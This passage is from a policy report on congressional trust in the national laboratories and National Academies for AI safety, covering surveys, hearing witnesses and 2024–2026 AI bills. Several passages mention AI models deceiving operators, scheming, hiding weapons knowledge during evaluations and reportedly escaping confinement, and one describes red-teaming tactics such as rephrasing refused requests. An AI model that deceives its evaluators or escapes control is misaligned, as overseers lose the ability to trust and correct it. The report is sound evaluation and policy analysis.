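The laboratories and the Academies also compete with organizations that publish continually on current bills. According to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026), governments cite think tanks more than any other source of science-based policy information in 13 of 17 issue areas. Congressional committees produced about 40 percent of the documents in the count, which also covers government bodies outside Congress.

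### Trust in scientists and in the National Academies

To find out whether trust might explain the citation gap, Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around policy, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, political journalists, company executives, judges, and state and local officials. The researchers asked respondents how much they trusted scientists to do various things. They also asked how trustworthy respondents considered the National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, on matters of public policy.

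| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists completely or partially to create unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Trust scientists completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Rate the National Academies "very trustworthy" | 61.2% | 22.8% |
| Rate the AAAS "very trustworthy" | 40.7% | 8.2% |

The third row is the most direct evidence on whether both parties accept what the Academies say. Democrats were nearly three times as likely as Republicans to give the Academies the top rating. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other attitudes. The 2024 draft lists racial resentment and belief in conspiracy theories among them.

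The result has limits. The published description of the sample lists congressional staff but not members of Congress, and the sample mixes those staff with many people who have never worked on a bill. The percentages also cover only the top rating, so a Republican who did not choose it may still have thought the Academies fairly trustworthy. Most Republicans in the survey trusted scientists at least partially to produce sound knowledge. The funders included two progressive groups, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, which a Republican skeptic might hold against the study, although its data and code are public. The ratings also predate the political conflict over the Academies in 2025 and 2026, since they already appeared in the January 2024 draft.

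Trust in scientists in general is a poor guide to trust in a particular institution. Republicans were almost three times as likely to rate the Academies very trustworthy as to rate the AAAS that way, though both are prominent national bodies of scientists. A person may trust scientists in general but think one institution picks its committees badly, or distrust university scientists but respect people who maintain nuclear weapons. So Republicans could well trust the national laboratories more than the Academies, but the study reports no rating of the laboratories.

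Polls of the public are not a good measure of lawmakers' trust either, because they would make officials look more distrustful than they are. Furnas and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 likely voters the same questions about scientists, and in each party the political professionals trusted scientists considerably more than the voters did. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of American adults trust information from government agencies. That might worry a lawmaker who plans to defend a vote by quoting a federal laboratory, but it does not show whether the lawmaker believes the laboratory.

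Public opinion may not reach lawmakers. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought and so misjudged it.

### Who testifies before Congress

Invitations to testify are a better measure of consultation than citations, because a committee has to choose each witness. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings held from 1960 to 2018 and sorts them into 18 types by organization. Federal officials made up 25 percent of witnesses. Think tanks and universities together supplied 8.5 percent, slightly less than corporations at 8.9 percent. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its peak in the late 1970s.

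The 18 witness types do not include one for the national laboratories or the Academies. Coders might classify the director of Los Alamos as a federal official, a researcher or a company employee, depending on how they read the affiliation. The data therefore cannot show how often the laboratories or the Academies testify, but they do show when committees want the kind of advice they give.

Ban and colleagues compared what different witnesses contribute by measuring the share of words associated with analysis in each witness's House testimony. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a federal official used around 32 more of these words than a private citizen. This measures style more than quality, since a witness can use analytical language and still be wrong.

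House committees invited researchers and federal officials more often when members were still learning about a subject and had no specific bill to consider. At hearings on a bill, a larger share of witnesses came from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups, from whose testimony members can learn who will support or oppose it. If AI hearings follow this pattern, a laboratory scientist is more likely to testify at a general hearing on the technology than at a hearing on the text of a bill. Committees may then settle the bill's details after hearing mostly from interested groups.

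Party control of the House made no detectable difference to the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities, even though Democratic committees cite more science in their documents. The parties may still invite different researchers, since the category includes both university scientists and partisan think tanks.

The mix of witnesses did depend on whether the President and the House majority belonged to the same party. When they belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two points. The drop was concentrated on issues the President had made a priority. Ban and colleagues argue that a House majority wants the officials' expertise but does not want to give an opposing President's appointees a platform.

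This could affect the laboratories if members of Congress see their scientists as the President's people, as Sessions did in 1999. The Academies are less closely tied to the White House and might benefit from divided government, although the study did not test this.

Ban and colleagues also studied how House committees' use of outside experts changed after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. In the two committees that had used the office most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees. OTA staff had helped committees find suitable scientists and make sense of experts who disagreed, so losing them may have made outside advice harder to use. The evidence comes from only two committees, and House leaders cut committee staff in the same year,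 which could account for part of the fall.

### What a briefing can change

Citations and invitations don't show whether advice changes lawmakers' minds, but political scientists can test this directly by giving information to some legislators and not to others. Zelizer (2018) ran such an experiment in a state legislature and reported it in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* He said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he spent a couple of years in a Southern state, which he did not name, working for a caucus, a group of legislators who share an interest.

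The caucus dealt with veterans' affairs. Over about a month, Zelizer met 76 legislators one at a time and gave each nonpartisan research on a random selection of the veterans' bills before the legislature. Because the selection was random, he could compare support for the same bill among legislators who had been briefed on it and those who had not. His main measure was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs on to a colleague's bill.

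The briefings raised the number of cosponsors by 60 percent. Legislators who learned from a briefing that one bill contained a drafting error were less likely to cosponsor or vote for it. They were evidently responding to the content of the research, not just being polite to a visitor.

The briefings also influenced legislators who took cues from briefed colleagues. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer reported that legislators who had no briefing but shared an office with someone who did moved nearly 80 percent as far as those who were briefed. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, where everyone had to vote. A laboratory or an Academies committee might therefore influence many members of Congress by informing the few whom their colleagues follow on technology.

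The briefings had the largest effect on legislators who already leaned toward a bill and did little to persuade those who didn't, so better information moved the two groups further apart. A laboratory's briefing on a dangerous model could likewise strengthen support for regulation among members who already favor it without persuading the rest.

Zelizer got a different result in a separate experiment, in which a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed bills it had chosen at random. Support for those bills rose, and it rose most among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Zelizer was not sure why. One possibility he raised is that legislators are more uncertain about the other party's bills and that discussion removes some of the doubt.

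Lawmakers' response to advice may also depend on who gives it. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which legislators responded more to a nonpartisan legislative staff member than to a citizen advocate or professional lobbyists. A national laboratory scientist has the advantage of not promoting a bill, but comes from outside the legislature and from an institution that depends on federal money.

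Conditions in these experiments were very different from those in Congress when it considers AI bills. Zelizer deliberately used bills with broad bipartisan support. The legislators he studied worked part time with few staff, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so his briefings had little competition. A member of Congress considering an AI bill has more staff, faces stronger party pressure and hears from many companies and advocacy groups, so a single briefing would probably have less effect.

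### Surveys about AI

We found no survey of whom members of Congress or their staff trust on AI safety, and none in which officials at any level rated the national laboratories or the Academies as sources on AI. In the closest surveys, state legislators said whom they would listen to, local officials said whether they felt informed, and federal policymakers said where they got their information.

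Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021, they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. Each respondent ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. The groups were advocacy organizations, members of the public, private companies, international bodies, the federal government, the media, and academic researchers and think tanks.

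The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked much higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and somewhat more to academics, whom they ranked second on average, while Republicans ranked them third. On more specific questions, the parties agreed about academics. Both ranked academics and think tanks second on the ethical and social effects of AI and third on security and economic competition.

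This is mildly good news for the Academies, because they answer specific questions and draw heavily on academics. But the survey's categories are too broad to show how legislators regard the Academies or the national laboratories in particular. "Academic researchers and think tanks" groups an Academies committee with partisan think tanks, and a national laboratory would probably fall under "the federal government", along with the White House. Democrats seemed slightly keener to hear from the federal government, possibly because Joe Biden was President at the time. With so few replies, the survey could also have missed moderate differences between the parties. The question was also about whom to listen to, not whom to trust. A legislator might want to hear from a company because the bill would affect it, but believe little of what its lobbyist said.

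Jacobson and colleagues also compared two AI debates in Colorado. In 2021, insurers and business groups fought consumer and civil rights groups over a bill on AI in insurance pricing. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, which passed with some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but only two witnesses opposed the 2022 bill, so weaker industry resistance could also explain the difference.

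There is better survey data on local officials. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. More than half said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. Even so, most supported government regulation of AI, and that support rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Among Republicans, it rose from 43 to 68 percent.

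Democrats and Republicans in this survey expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate. An adviser who convinced both parties that a risk was real might therefore still not get them to agree on a law. The survey shows that many officials lack information, but it did not cover where they would look for it. Few of these officials expected to make decisions about AI soon, and none of them votes on federal bills.

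*AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Twenty-seven percent said that AI tools informed their views on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and about the same share as said so of experts or web searches. Thirty percent of Republicans found the tools helpful in forming a view, compared with 23 percent of Democrats, the reverse of the party gap in trust in scientists. Axios does not explain how Penta chose its respondents or separate Congress from the agencies, and using a tool does not imply trusting it. Still, congressional aides can now get quick answers about the dangers of frontier models from a chatbot whose maker may have a stake in the bill they are working on.

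## What roles do AI bills and hearings give the laboratories and the Academies?

A member of Congress who drafts a bill on AI safety has to name someone to test the models, and that choice is evidence of whom the member would rely on. In the bills and drafts of 2024 to 2026, members worried about nuclear weapons chose the Department of Energy, which would draw on its laboratories. Some others chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, and gave the laboratories a supporting role. The rest chose private auditors. Only one of the bills gives the National Academies a central task, and it has no cosponsors.

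Members can introduce a bill with little effort, and they may pick an agency because it employs people in their state or district or because their own committee oversees it. But a bill has to specify details that praise at a hearing can leave vague, such as whether a company must hand over its model and who in Congress learns the result.

### Testing inside the Energy Department

Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a former Democrat who chaired the energy committee as an independent, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed the *Department of Energy AI Act* in 2024. Most of the bill was about using the department's supercomputers and data to build AI for science, energy and defense. The laboratories would run at least eight new AI research centers. As introduced, the bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, with at least $30 million a year for each center.

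A smaller part of the bill would require the Secretary of Energy to run a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, starting from a list of worrying abilities. These included helping to produce nuclear weapons information, writing malware that could threaten critical infrastructure, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The committee's amended version of November 2024 added vulnerability to hackers and a catch-all for unforeseen risks. The bill also directed the department to seek partnerships with private companies, but as introduced it did not require any developer to submit a model.

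The laboratories influenced this bill before anyone introduced it. The bill required the department's strategic plan for AI to be consistent with two reports from laboratory workshops, one from 2023 on AI for science, energy and security, and one from 2024 on AI for energy. Before senators wrote the bill, Rick Stevens, an Argonne computer scientist who had helped write the 2023 report, testified about AI to Manchin's committee in September 2023, alongside the deputy energy secretary. The reports were largely about what the laboratories could do with AI, and the bill would have brought the laboratories a great deal of money.

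Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much tougher bill in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI systems. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs so that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing".

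Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior). A developer that refused could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

The ban on release applies only to developers that refuse to take part in testing or withhold information. A company that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report. The two senators left the decision about what counts as too dangerous to a later Congress, which would have the test results.

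The program's tests would be classified, and its red-teaming would have to match or exceed the methods that real attackers are likely to use. It would arrange assessments by independent third parties where feasible. The Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight and would update it every year. The plan would cover trends in the results, possible licensing rules and any need for a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

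Some of its tasks go beyond measurement. The department would have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence", escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose government responses, including nationalization. Assessing these risks requires forecasts, the kind of judgment that divided senators in the test-ban debate. A laboratory could report how often a model deceived its operators in a test and still have no agreed way to estimate when a later model might escape control.

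The bill assigns the testing to the Secretary and does not name the laboratories in the sections that set up the program, though the department would have few other places to do this kind of classified work. Neither sponsor represents a state with a national laboratory, so local jobs do not explain their choice. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, represents Tennessee, which has Oak Ridge. A March 2026 draft from her office contains a title on AI risk whose section headings match those of the Hawley–Blumenthal program.

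### The ATOMIC Act, step by step

In July 2026, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower version of the same idea in the House. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish a nuclear evaluation program for advanced AI. The national laboratories would test the models, according to Jacobs's office (*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

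The program would cover only the largest developers. Jacobs's office sets the threshold at $2 billion of investment in AI over five years. Deseret News (2026) reports that a company could also qualify by using enough computing power, and that the bill counts a model as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. (The newspaper writes "per second", but a training threshold is normally a total.) The newspaper says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta have probably used that much.

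A reporter asked Andrew Caprio, Maloy's military legislative assistant, about smaller companies whose models might be just as useful for nuclear misuse. Caprio said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had built its model by asking American systems millions of questions and learning from the answers, so testing the biggest models would effectively test the smaller ones too. His argument is stronger for knowledge than for safeguards. A model trained on another model's answers may acquire much of the same knowledge, but it won't necessarily learn to refuse the same requests. If a laboratory found that a large American model reliably refused to discuss weapon design, that would be weak evidence that a smaller model trained on its answers would refuse too.

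Covered developers would then give the evaluators secure access to their models and the technical information needed for meaningful tests. *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, from the Utah radio station KDXU, describes this as a requirement, and the bill includes protections for trade secrets. The sponsors' announcement does not mention a penalty for refusing, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal put the penalty near the beginning of their bill.

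With access arranged, laboratory staff would look for models that produce sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safeguards, behave deceptively or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. Caprio called this red-teaming. Deseret News also gives the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", which has five parts:

- A model gives technical help that is likely to serve someone trying to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully.
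- A model generates restricted data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and material.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A terrorist group or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to such a system or interferes with it.
- A model engages in scheming, meaning deception of its operators, that relates to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

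The first two are close to the weapons laboratories' traditional work, because judging whether an answer would help a bomb maker requires secret knowledge of how bombs work. Scheming is less familiar to the laboratories, and Maloy and Jacobs gave them only the part that involves deception about nuclear matters.

The department would send Congress its first report within a year, describing trends, capabilities and risks and recommending whether Congress should pass further laws. It would update the report annually until the program ended after seven years. Like the yearly stockpile assessment, that schedule would require the department to report even when the results were awkward. But the laboratory directors' stockpile reports reach Congress unchanged, and under the ATOMIC Act, as its sponsors describe it, the department writes the report. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill likewise has the Secretary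 write the plan. A member who suspected the administration of softening a finding would want to see the laboratory's original text.

The Secretary also has reasons to want AI to succeed. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the bill came a week after the White House announced plans to put $5 billion into its Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI in science that involves both the department and the NNSA.

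The two sponsors describe their bill differently. Jacobs spoke of "common-sense guardrails". Caprio said that testing models was "not putting guardrails on it" and that Maloy and other lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Maloy said people who had approached her wanted good AI regulation without too much of it. Because the bill is limited to research, both members can support it before they agree on regulation. That may be why it attracted sponsors from both parties, but Maloy and Jacobs might disagree about what to do if the first report recommended that companies delay a model.

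### NIST in charge, with the laboratories helping

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, has proposed a more modest role for the laboratories since 2023, when he introduced the first version of the TEST AI Act. His announcement, *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, describes months of discussions with NIST, the Energy Department and several laboratories, including Sandia. His cosponsors were Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois and Republicans John Thune of South Dakota, Jim Risch of Idaho and Blackburn.

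According to Sen. Luján's office's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), NIST and the Energy Department would, in that version, build testbeds together, some classified if necessary, to help evaluate AI systems and prevent their misuse. The testbeds would benefit commercial systems as well as federal ones.

The narrower *TEST AI Act of 2025* would have NIST run a pilot program to find out whether testbeds can help develop measurement standards, only for AI systems that federal agencies use. The Energy Department would give NIST access to its staff and facilities, but the Secretary of Energy would decide how much access was necessary. A working group of up to 10 people from government, business and universities would choose what to measure. The bill suggests reliability, security, privacy and bias, among other qualities. It does not mention weapons or deception, and it does not require developers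 to take part.

The 2025 bill would also produce results slowly. The two departments would have 180 days to agree on how to work together, then 90 days to set up the working group, which would have a year to write a strategy. NIST would have to build its testbeds within two years of enactment and report to Congress within 180 days of completing the first demonstration. Congress could therefore wait about two and a half years for a single report, which would cover the testing method and not whether a particular frontier model was dangerous.

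Four of the five senators behind the 2025 version of the TEST AI Act (Luján, Durbin, Risch and Blackburn) represent states with a national laboratory. The fifth, Vermont Democrat Peter Welch, does not. In *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), published by his office, Risch called the Idaho National Laboratory a leader in AI, national security and cybersecurity. The four senators' local interest, like that of Bingaman and Domenici in the polygraph dispute, makes their support weaker evidence that they trust the laboratories.

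The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give NIST even greater priority. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it with Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. It would write CAISI into law as a center that helps companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI. The center would study safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but would get no new enforcement powers. It would use information that is public or that companies chose to provide.

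The laboratories appear here as partners, in roles that do not include judging whether a model is safe. The center would have a consortium of outside advisers that includes federal laboratories. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, says the bill would also create testbeds with the national laboratories to speed up innovation, including one for discovering new materials that NIST and the Energy Department would share. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes the laboratory testbeds as a way to accelerate breakthroughs in AI, quantum computing and robotics.

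The bill's secrecy rules would also limit what lawmakers could learn. Only the company and the center could see material the company had marked confidential. The center could share combined results that don't identify a company, but a laboratory helping with a test might never see the confidential part. Congress would receive an annual report on what the consortium's members had contributed to the center's work. The report could show that cooperation was going well without revealing what anyone had found in a particular model. However, the bill relies on companies to volunteer information, and they are more likely to do so on these terms.

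### Auditors, emergency powers and Cantwell's framework

The broadest bipartisan proposal gives the laboratories little prominence. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act with two members from each party. Roll Call reports that the 269-page draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) includes testbeds that several agencies would share, along with sections on jobs, training and many other subjects.

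When Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill in July, they started with independent audits. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), licensed private organizations would review the largest developers' safety plans, governance and risk monitoring. This resembles a financial audit more than a laboratory evaluation, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan for nuclear risks without knowing whether the model's answers would help someone build a bomb. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls the earlier draft the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation.

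Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they judge also pay them. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have GAO, Congress's own auditor, report every year on whether the audit industry is staying independent of AI developers, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Other members have turned to different departments for quick action. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confinement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against a dangerous system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of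 national intelligence. Rep. Moran's office's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted the month before, would have certain developers report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Neither bill makes the Energy Department the central authority when a model gets out of control, perhaps because both are about responding to events and Moran and Lieu had no need for a laboratory.

On October 7, 2026, Cantwell published principles that are much stricter than her earlier bill with Young. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under the principles, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models covering catastrophic risks, including loss of control and AI agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and third-party testers would evaluate models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether companies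 complied. Companies would also have to report safety incidents. The framework has no legislative text yet, and Cantwell's staff have not settled on penalties, which could be civil or criminal.

An aide to the committee's Democrats told Roll Call that national security expertise might be necessary, for example, to test whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon. The aide said the committee might look to a third party to test whether AI agents deceive their operators and escape.

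The distinction makes practical sense because grading a model's answer about bomb design requires knowing which details are correct and important, and the law restricts who may know them. Testing for deception usually requires no nuclear secrets. The tester needs access to the model and enough skill in designing experiments to create a situation in which the model would gain by misleading its operator, and then observes what it does. If lawmakers adopted the aide's division, the laboratories would have a strong claim to the weapons tests and would compete with universities, nonprofit groups and companies for the rest.

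The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead have the Energy Department test for scheming of every kind. Tests for weapons knowledge and tests for deception also overlap, because a model that hid what it knew about weapons during an evaluation could pass when it should have failed. So even a laboratory responsible only for weapons questions would need staff who understand deception, or a third party with the right clearances to work beside its staff.

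Cantwell may have chosen NIST for reasons other than doubts about the laboratories. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which received both of the NIST bills described above, and would be a likely chair if her party won the Senate. Her state also has the Pacific Northwest laboratory. The committee also received the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, although that bill would place its program in the Energy Department, so a chair who preferred NIST could decline to act on it.

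The Republican leaders have other priorities. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and he wants a federal standard that deals with the growing number of state laws. Thune, now the majority leader, is working on an AI bill without Cantwell. He supported a testing role for the Energy Department when he cosponsored the first TEST AI Act, but that was three years earlier and for a voluntary program.

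### The Academies as a source of grants

H.R. 6402, introduced in December 2025, is the only bill that gives the Academies a central task, and the task is unusual. The bill would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant program for safe AI models and research on AI safety. It states that AI brings unknown risks and that research on reducing them is urgent.

The bill assigns the job to the "Director of the National Academy of Sciences", but the Academy has a president, not a director. The mistake is minor, though it suggests that the drafters did not work closely with the Academy. The bill also departs from the usual arrangement between Congress and the Academies, the consensus study, in which lawmakers put a question to a balanced committee whose members have no program to defend. Under the bill, the Academy would choose which AI safety researchers to fund, and a later Academies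 committee might have to judge their work.

Before making any grants, the Academy would consult industry, government, universities and the public on principles for the program. Within a year, it would send a detailed proposal to the House science committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, according to a summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills. The proposal would include a budget and an evaluation of existing AI models, covering their structure, how their makers build in safety, and the methods used to weigh risks and benefits to society. An Academies committee could do much of this from published papers and company documents. For the parts that require querying models, it would need a testbed and access to the models.

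The bill's position is weak, since AIP's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) lists no cosponsors from either party. One member's bill is little evidence that lawmakers would rely on the Academies for AI safety. The other bills don't include the Academies, but that isn't strong evidence of distrust, because most of those bills concern testing, which the Academies can't do. Congress can also order an Academies study through an appropriations act, without a separate bill, as it did for the Dietary Guidelines.

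### Proposed and enacted roles

Existing law gives the laboratories and the Academies a much smaller role than these proposals would. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 created an AI research program at the Energy Department that Manchin and Murkowski meant to build on. The same act required an Academies study of how AI affects the workforce. Neither provision requires an assessment of whether a frontier model is dangerous.

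Presidents have given the Energy Department more responsibility for AI risks than Congress has. The findings in the Manchin–Murkowski bill cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made the Secretary of Energy responsible for developing testbeds and national security protections. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before Congress had written its assignments into law. In 2026 he signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

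Hearings let the laboratories explain their work but do not assign them any. The four laboratory directors who testified in February 2025 spoke about their research in general, and Stevens testified in 2023, before there was a bill, which fits the pattern that Ban and colleagues found. His testimony may have helped the senators who later wrote one, but it did not commit anyone to act on a laboratory's findings.

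The table compares the main proposals and gives the latest status of each in the available records. The status of H.R. 6402 comes from LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the status of the Future of AI Innovation Act from PolicyRisk, and the status of both the TEST AI Act and the ATOMIC Act from AIP.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Body chosen and task | Must developers cooperate? | What Congress would receive | Latest recorded status |
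|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) | Manchin (I), Murkowski (R) | Energy Department and laboratories: AI research and risk evaluation | No | Annual report, as introduced | Committee approved it in 2024; expired in January 2025 |
| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | Luján (D), Blackburn (R), Durbin (D), Risch (R), Welch (D) | NIST with the Energy Department: testbeds for measurement standards | No | One report | Introduced May 2025; no further action by April 2026 |
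| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department: classified tests of advanced AI | Yes, with fines | Plan within 360 days, then annual updates | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| H.R. 6402 | One House member | National Academy of Sciences: grants for safe AI | No | Proposal and budget within a year | Sent to House science committee, December 2025; no further action by June 2026 |
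| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young (R), Cantwell (D), Blackburn (R), Hickenlooper (D) | CAISI: voluntary standards, with laboratory testbeds | No | Annual report on the consortium | Introduced February 2026; no further action by September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Several agencies: shared testbeds; private auditors in the FRONTIER Act | Yes, for audits | Annual GAO report on auditors, in the FRONTIER Act | Draft, June 2026; FRONTIER Act introduced July 2026 |
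| ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | Maloy (R), Jacobs (D) | NNSA and laboratories: nuclear tests | Yes | Report within a year, then annual updates | Introduced July 2026; no further action by August 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | NIST: standards; government and third parties: tests | Yes, penalties undecided | Not specified | Principles only, October 2026 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of the pending bills that have not become law by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

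## What can the national laboratories test in an AI model, and who can check the results?

The Energy Department and its laboratories have tested frontier models since at least April 2024, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI bill. They do this under voluntary agreements with the companies that make the models. Their expertise is strongest on nuclear weapons. Few people outside the government know enough to judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb maker, so the nuclear results are also the hardest for outsiders to check. The laboratories are more open about their work on biology and on attacks against AI systems, but that work has so far shown little about how dangerous the newest models are.

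### How an evaluation works

Laboratories use different procedures and do not publish all of them, but they generally follow the same sequence when evaluating whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Before testing begins, the company and the laboratory agree on which version of the model the staff will test, where it will run, how long they will have access, who may see the results, and whether the model's safeguards will stay on. A test without safeguards measures what the model knows, while a test with them measures what a member of the public could get out of it. A company could truthfully quote a reassuring result from a test with safeguards even if a test without them had been alarming.

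The staff then write a threat scenario, which describes who they are worried about. An amateur working alone and a government weapons program need different kinds of help, so the same answer from a model could be valuable to one and useless to the other.

Next, specialists red-team the model. They ask for help with parts of the task, rephrase requests the model refuses, and break a suspicious question into pieces that look harmless. They may also use automated sets of questions, which are easier to repeat on the next model but less inventive than a person's questions.

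The specialists score each answer on whether it is correct and usable, and whether the person in the scenario could have found the same help through a search engine. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from the AI system "uplift". Without the comparison to a search engine, a model that only repeated a public textbook would look like a new danger.

A classification reviewer decides which parts of the record are secret. In nuclear work, the secret parts can include the model's answers, because a correct statement about weapon design may be secret even if the model pieced it together from public sources. The laboratory then gives the government a full report and tells the company everything its staff are legally allowed to know.

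### Nuclear tests of Anthropic's models

The best-documented tests of AI models for nuclear risks are the NNSA's tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Marina Favaro, who oversees the company's national security policy, later told WIRED that the NNSA had since tested successive versions of Claude and sent the company feedback, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

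After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as they happen. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares the classifier to an email spam filter.

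Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using invented prompts protected its customers' privacy and the government's secrets. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the test. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

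Invented prompts are easier to classify than real conversations. The NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and the prompts, so the test was unlikely to expose a kind of dangerous conversation that the agency had not thought of. When Anthropic turned the classifier on for part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A further check, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

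All these figures describe the filter. Anthropic's account gives no figures for what Claude itself revealed to the NNSA's specialists, which a lawmaker would most want to know.

### The Los Alamos biology study

Los Alamos has published a biology evaluation in enough detail for outsiders to examine. The original plan was more ambitious. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it and the laboratory would measure how well GPT-4o, a model with vision and voice capabilities, helped experts and novices with safe laboratory tasks.

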